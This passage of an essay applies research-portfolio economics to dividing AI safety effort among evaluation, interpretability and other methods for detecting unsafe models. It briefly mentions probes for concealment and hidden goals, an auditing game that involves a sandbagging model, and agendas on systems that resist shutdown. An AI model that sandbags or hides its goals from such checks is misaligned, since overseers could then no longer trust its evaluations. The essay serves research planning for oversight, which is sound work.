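With 20 unsafe models in each group, a detector should miss about two if its miss rate is 0.1 and about ten if it is 0.5, which is usually enough to tell the two rates apart. The difficulty is getting that many unsafe models. If training on the detector leaves only 5% of models unsafe, researchers would need about 400 training runs to get 20. That is feasible for small models but not for the largest, so developers of the largest models would have to judge whether results from small models apply to theirs.

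## Dividing research effort among the methods

Training 400 models to test one detector would use money and staff that could go to other research. A company choosing tools for a release audit can compare the tools' error rates, but a funder choosing research projects has to decide before anyone knows which will produce a working tool. So the funder may be right to support two projects even if the finished tools would be substitutes.

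### Paying for two attempts

Suppose a working probe for concealment and a set of realistic new scenarios would each be worth £10 million to the company, but the pair would be worth only £11 million. If both already worked and the company had one, it would pay at most £1 million for the other. Suppose instead that neither exists yet and that each research project has an independent 30% chance of success. The probe project alone is worth £3 million on average. The scenario project adds another £2.19 million, mostly because there is a 21% chance that it succeeds and the probe project fails.

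The company should fund both projects at £1.5 million each. If both succeed, it might use only one of the tools, but funding the other wouldn't have been a mistake. The projects are also substitutes, since £2.19 million is less than £3 million, but they are much weaker substitutes than the finished tools.

The economist Richard Nelson studied choices like this for the RAND Corporation, which was examining how the US Air Force ran its research. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) found the strongest case for parallel projects when the advance sought is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through Nelson's example of a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of showing a good design. Finishing a good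 design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing any other design takes $100 million and 50 months. The air force finishes only one design, choosing a good one if any prototype produced it.

The last column of the table adds $1 million for every month of waiting, which is the cost of delay Nelson assumed.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
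| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the air force is less likely to have to finish a poor design. Scherer added the plan in the last row, which Nelson had left out. This plan is slow but costs the least, because the air force stops building prototypes as soon as it has a good one. It would be the best of the five plans if a month's delay cost less than about $0.5 million.

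Scherer measures the harm of delay by the benefits people lose while they wait. For AI safety, those benefits depend on how soon developers will release models that existing tests can't assess. Funders can try one approach at a time if such models are ten years away. But if they are two years away, a tool that takes five years to build will come too late for them, and several parallel attempts are easier to justify.

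### Why projects may be too similar

A backup project is less useful if it tends to fail when the original does. If two projects each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% when their outcomes are independent, about 40% when the correlation between them is 0.5, and 30% when they always succeed or fail together.

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, argue that competition can make projects too similar. In their model, society benefits only from the best result, no matter who produces it, but the winner gets the reward. A team that moves away from its rival's approach raises the chance that one of them succeeds when the other fails. Society gains from this, but the team ignores the part of the gain that goes to its rival.

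Suppose a rival team is developing a probe and has a 30% chance of success. A new team can work on a similar probe, also with a 30% chance, or on an unusual method with a 20% chance. The new team's success would have a correlation of 0.5 with the rival's if it chose the probe, and would be independent of it if it chose the unusual method. The new team gets all the credit if only it succeeds and half if both teams do.

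| New team's choice | Chance that at least one team succeeds | New team's expected share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Similar probe | 40.5% | 0.20 |
| Unusual method | 44.0% | 0.17 |

The funder would prefer the unusual method, but the team would choose the similar probe. The funder could correct the team's choice by paying more for work on the unusual method.

Other economists have reached different conclusions. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither society nor firms prefer correlation for its own sake. That is compatible with the example, where the team chooses the similar probe only because the unusual method is less likely to work. *The road not taken*, an article on competition between firms, concludes that more intense competition makes projects more varied and reduces duplication. These are all theoretical results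 about firms, so they give funders a reason to check for duplication in safety research but don't show that there is too much of it.

Researchers may also stay too close to existing work even when they aren't competing with each other. Mandler (2011) argues that if scientists choose the projects with the highest expected value, they may prefer slight variations on existing work to new lines of research that would eventually produce more. New lines are riskier and can lead to more follow-up projects. Mandler finds that less communication between scientists can reduce the problem, which is awkward for a field where people want to share safety findings quickly.

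Dasgupta and Maskin exclude independent confirmation of a result from their argument against duplication. This exception is important for safety research because a second team that tests a probe on its own set of unsafe models provides evidence about the probe's error rates, even though it duplicates the first team's work.

Similar projects can be an advantage if the company needs both tools to work. Two projects that each have a 30% chance of success will both succeed 9% of the time if they are independent, but 30% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Variety is therefore most useful among projects that could replace one another.

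### Dividing ten units of effort

Suppose a funder has ten units of effort to divide between evaluation and interpretability. Spending x units on a method gives it a probability of working of

q = 1 − exp(−x/5).

Five units of effort give a probability of 63% and ten give 86%, so returns diminish. The table applies the earlier formulas to a company that needs both methods and to a company that needs only one. The last column adds a 5% chance that a shared cause makes both methods fail, however good they are.

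| Split | Success if the company needs both | Risk if either is enough | Risk with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.40 | 0.135 | 0.179 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.26 | 0.135 | 0.179 |
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.179 |

If the company needs both methods, neglecting one greatly increases the risk. If either is enough, the split makes no difference, because exp(−x/5) × exp(−(10 − x)/5) is always exp(−2). This result depends on the exponential curve, and a different curve could favour an even split or a concentrated one. The shared cause keeps the risk at or above 0.05, whatever the curve and however much the funder spends on these two methods.

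Spreading effort across methods helps if each has its own weakness. Suppose one condition defeats evaluation 5% of the time and an independent condition defeats interpretability 5% of the time. With ten units of effort, an even split leaves a risk of 16.0%, compared with 17.9% if everything goes to one method. With 30 units, the figures are 0.9% and 5.2%. Splitting effort therefore helps a well-funded field more than a small one.

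The same is true of a third method that works when the shared cause defeats the other two. Suppose this method makes half as much progress per unit of effort as the others. With a budget of ten units, the funder should spend nothing on it, because ordinary failures are still the larger problem. It becomes worth funding when the budget passes about 15 units. With 30 units, the funder should spend about half on it, which cuts the risk from 5.2% to 2.2%. Dung and Mai's search for techniques that fail in different conditions is therefore most useful once the main methods are fairly strong.

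### Choosing one project at a time

A funder can also build a portfolio by repeatedly choosing the project that adds most to those it already supports. Computer scientists call this a greedy rule. Bai and Bilmes (2018), in *Greed is Still Good*, explain that it works well when the projects are substitutes. If the projects also cost the same and adding one never lowers the portfolio's value, a greedy choice of k projects achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best possible k. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) attributes this guarantee to Nemhauser and colleagues (1978).

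To see why, suppose the best k projects are worth 100 together and the funder's current portfolio is worth 40. Adding all k projects would raise the total by at least 60. Because the projects are substitutes, the gains from adding each one separately sum to at least 60, so at least one project must add 60/k or more. The greedy choice is the project that adds the most, so it also adds at least 60/k. Each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, so after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e.

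The argument fails for complements, because they can be worth much more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose the funder can afford two projects out of three. New scenarios would be worth £3 million. A tool for finding the cause of a fault and a technique for repairing it would be worth £10 million together, but nothing separately. A funder following the greedy rule chooses the scenarios first, and since neither of the other projects then adds anything by itself, ends up with £3 million of value instead of £10 million.

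The greedy rule can fail more badly when projects are worth little alone. For a portfolio made up only of complements, Bai and Bilmes divide each project's value alone by the value it adds when all the others are in place. If the lowest ratio is 40%, the rule achieves at least 40% of the best possible value. If any project is worthless alone, the guarantee is zero.

Feldman and Izsak (2014), in *Constrained Monotone Function Maximization and the Supermodular Degree*, count, for each project, how many others could raise its value. If the highest count is zero, their greedy method guarantees at least 63% of the best possible total value. The guarantee falls to 39% if the highest count is one and 28% if it is two. Using the method requires knowing which projects raise the value of which others, so a funder would have to ask researchers what else their work depends on.

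Feldman and Izsak also describe a case where even a clever search is almost hopeless. If the funder could choose ten of 20 projects, one set of ten would be valuable and every other set of ten would be worthless. There are 184,756 possible sets, and until the funder finds the right one, nothing it tries gives a clue.

Real research is unlikely to be this extreme, and a funder with a short list can check for complements directly, since twenty projects make only 190 pairs. The funder could ask researchers which pairs would be worth much more together than separately, then treat each of those pairs as a single project. In the example with three projects, the tool and the repair technique would then rank well above the third project.

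New results can turn substitutes into complements, as in the examples from Shah and colleagues, so a funder that waits for the results of one project before choosing the next should also reconsider pairs it has rejected.

### How a field can stay with the weaker method

Complements can also be a problem when many researchers choose projects separately. In *Complementary Information and Learning Traps*, Liang and Mu (2020) model researchers who work one after another on the same question. Each chooses the study that will immediately reduce uncertainty the most, then publishes the result.

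In their main example, researchers want to learn an unknown quantity ω and can choose between three kinds of study:

X₁ = 3ω + b + noise,

X₂ = b + noise,

X₃ = ω + noise.

Each study has its own noise with variance 1, and b is an unknown bias. In AI safety, ω might be how dangerous a model is. X₃ would be a behavioural test, and X₁ would be a probe reading that is more sensitive to danger but also depends on something else, such as the model's writing style. X₂ would measure how much writing style affects the probe.

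Researchers who study both X₁ and X₂ can subtract the bias, leaving 3ω plus noise with a variance of 2. Their estimate of ω is then 2.25 times as precise as one from two behavioural tests. But if the bias is very uncertain, with a variance above 8, a single probe reading provides less information about ω than a single behavioural test, and measuring the bias alone provides none. So the first researcher runs a behavioural test. Because that test provides no information about the bias, the next researcher faces the same choice, and everyone keeps running behavioural tests.

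Liang and Mu call this a learning trap. The researchers eventually learn ω, but more slowly than they could. *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* (Liang and Mu 2018), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the delay can be arbitrarily large. If the probe's sensitivity were 10 instead of 3, the neglected pair would be 25 times as fast, but initial uncertainty would have to be much greater, with a variance above 99, for the trap to occur.

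A trap is possible only if researchers can answer their question without learning about every source of bias. Otherwise they learn about the biases as they work and eventually find the best studies. In the example, the unknowns are ω and b, and researchers can learn ω from behavioural tests alone, so they never have to learn about b. If they had to understand b to interpret behavioural tests, they would also learn how to read the probe by using those tests.

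The auditing game for sandbagging shows how this could happen. A study of how probes respond to odd but harmless models would not have found a sandbagger by itself, but it could have given the blue team a reason to trust the probe scores that pointed to Cedar as a sandbagger.

One solution is for a funder to pay for research on the bias. In the example, a single study of X₂ is enough, because it reduces the variance of the bias to less than 1. The next probe reading is then worth more than four behavioural tests, and later researchers choose between X₁ and X₂ without further help. Liang and Mu also suggest rewarding researchers for what they learn over many periods, as universities do when they award tenure for a body of work.

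In the basic model, a very patient society loses little on average because it eventually learns the answer. If the unknown quantities keep changing, the average loss can be large. That version is closer to AI safety, where the risks and a probe's biases may differ with each new model.

The trap exists because the bias study is useful only in combination with the probe. Shah and colleagues attribute such traps to the same geometry of decision boundaries that drives their own results, but that can't be the whole explanation. The researchers in Liang and Mu's model estimate a number and lose more the further they are from the truth, so they have no boundary between two options to cross.

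The model also assumes that researchers know how informative each kind of study would be. In practice, nobody knows whether a better understanding of probes would make them more useful than behavioural tests. Researchers who stay with behavioural tests may be stuck with the less useful method, or they may have judged correctly that probes are unlikely to work.

### What is known about the current division

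A funder needs to know how much effort each method already receives. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third in a series of annual surveys of the field. Its writers say they aren't specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry.

The website for the survey Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) lists papers by research agenda. Its evaluation agendas include capability evaluations (34 papers), autonomy (13), situational awareness and self-awareness (11), weapons of mass destruction (6) and measures of progress towards general AI (5). These counts suggest where evaluation researchers publish, but not how much work they do, because a paper may take one person a month or a large team a year.

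Staff numbers would be a better measure, but they are very uncertain. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time people work on that form of scalable oversight. If one unit in the allocation formula were one full-time researcher, the next researcher would add 37 times as much progress to a group of 2 as to a group of 20. A funder can't tell from such a wide estimate whether the area is neglected.

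Overlap between the methods adds to the difficulty. The entry on weak-to-strong generalisation includes Goel and colleagues' study of how similar different models' mistakes are, which is just as relevant to AI judges in evaluations. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists Sam Marks and Jacob Pfau among the people in that area, but Marks also proposed cognition-based oversight, and Pfau helped write the safety case based on debate. The list also includes Dario Amodei, who runs a company. Counting names would therefore give a poor estimate of how much work each method receives.

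Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) also counts agendas by the problem they address, listing 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 for the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist shutdown or modification. This count could help a funder find problems that few agendas address. But 24 agendas that rely on the same assumption might provide less protection than 6 that rely on different ones.

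### The pragmatic turn in interpretability

The survey treats the pragmatic approach that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has adopted as a separate agenda. Researchers apply lightweight tools such as probes and steering to specific safety problems instead of reverse-engineering a whole network. This should let them quickly build monitoring and control tools that have a measurable effect, for example in detecting hidden goals.

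As interpretability researchers move from explaining faults towards detecting them, their work may become more of a substitute for evaluation.

In the learning-trap model, quick feedback encourages researchers to choose projects that improve today's results, and they may neglect basic work that would make later tools much better. But feedback also shows them when an approach isn't working, as AuditBench did with sparse autoencoders. A team could spend most of its effort on practical problems and reserve some for work on the biases that limit its tools.

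### If AI makes some of the research cheap

AI models already run Anthropic's automated behavioural audits and write most feature descriptions. If models take over more of the research, productivity won't rise at the same rate in every area. Suppose automation makes evaluation research four times as productive and leaves interpretability unchanged. The table applies this assumption to the ten units of effort.

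| Situation | Best split before | Result before | Best split after | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company needs both | 5 on each | 40% success | 3.2 on evaluation, 6.8 on interpretability | 69% success |
| Either is enough, independent failures | Any | 13.5% risk | All on evaluation | 0.03% risk |
| Either is enough, 5% shared cause | Any | 17.9% risk | All on evaluation | 5.0% risk |

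If the company needs both methods, the funder should shift effort from evaluation, which AI has made cheaper, to interpretability, which is now the limiting factor. If either method is enough, the funder should shift effort towards evaluation instead. These cases correspond to low and high elasticities of substitution, respectively. With a shared cause, cheap evaluation soon brings the risk close to its minimum of 5%, and a different method is then worth more than further evaluation research.

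Cheaper research also makes parallel attempts more attractive. In Nelson's example, the best number of prototypes rises from three to seven if each costs $1 million instead of $10 million and everything else stays the same. But seven prototypes built by copies of one AI researcher may have the same faults, and someone still has to test them. Testing safety tools requires enough models that are known to be safe or unsafe, so research on such models could become more valuable as tools become cheaper to build.

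The loss of variety could outweigh the savings. Suppose human researchers have spent 30 units of effort on the two methods, and the total risk is 5.2%, including a 5% chance of a shared failure. The company then gives all the work to one AI model, which makes research far more productive but raises the chance of a shared failure to 10%. The total risk is now at least 10%, however much research the model does. If the researchers had spent only ten units, the risk would have been 17.9%, and the same change would have reduced it. A developer with strong methods should therefore be more careful about automating all of them with one model.

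### Objections to portfolio reasoning

One objection is that researchers aren't interchangeable. Someone who has spent years studying activations may be much less productive in debate research. Whether this matters depends on whether the company needs both methods or only one. Suppose it has eight units of effort on one method and two on the other, and moves three units from the first to the second. If it needs both methods, its chance of success improves as long as the researchers who move keep more than about 23% of their productivity. If either method is enough and the methods fail independently, the move gains nothing even at full productivity, so any loss of productivity makes it a mistake. Funders can avoid some of these losses by changing which new researchers they hire and train.

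Dividing effort can also leave every project too small. Dasgupta and Maskin accept that a single project is better when increasing returns outweigh the benefits of variety. Suppose the first four units spent on any method only pay for equipment and training, and progress then follows the same curve as before. If either method is enough, spending all ten units on one leaves a 30% risk of failure, while an even split leaves a 67% risk. If the company needs both, an even split succeeds only 3% of the time, so the funder should look for a larger budget or a partner.

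More basically, nobody knows the shape of these curves. The numbers here show how the best division depends on the assumptions, so a funder shouldn't use them to set a budget. A funder can start with modest projects, see which make progress and adjust. Scherer gives an example in which each project has a 5% chance of success and the aim is a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest plan runs 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 projects in successive periods, stopping when one succeeds. It starts small because an early success makes the later projects unnecessary.

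This gradual approach is especially good if early projects help later ones. A varied collection of models with planted flaws would help researchers working on all three methods, so there is a case for funding it before many of the tools they will test on it. Shah and colleagues also cite Che and Mierendorff, who found that it is best to spread attention when beliefs are uncertain and to concentrate it as they become more certain. Today's uncertainty is therefore a reason to spread effort for now, but it doesn't justify funding every area permanently.

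Funders can also use diversification as an excuse to support weak projects. Scherer found that it is worth funding more approaches when each is less likely to succeed, but each project still has to add more than it costs. In the example where a single working tool is worth £10 million and the probe project has a 30% chance of success, a £1.5 million backup needs at least a 21% chance of success, even if it is completely independent of the probe project. A backup with a 5% chance would add less than £0.4 million, so its supporters would have to show that it could do something the probe couldn't, or that it costs much less.
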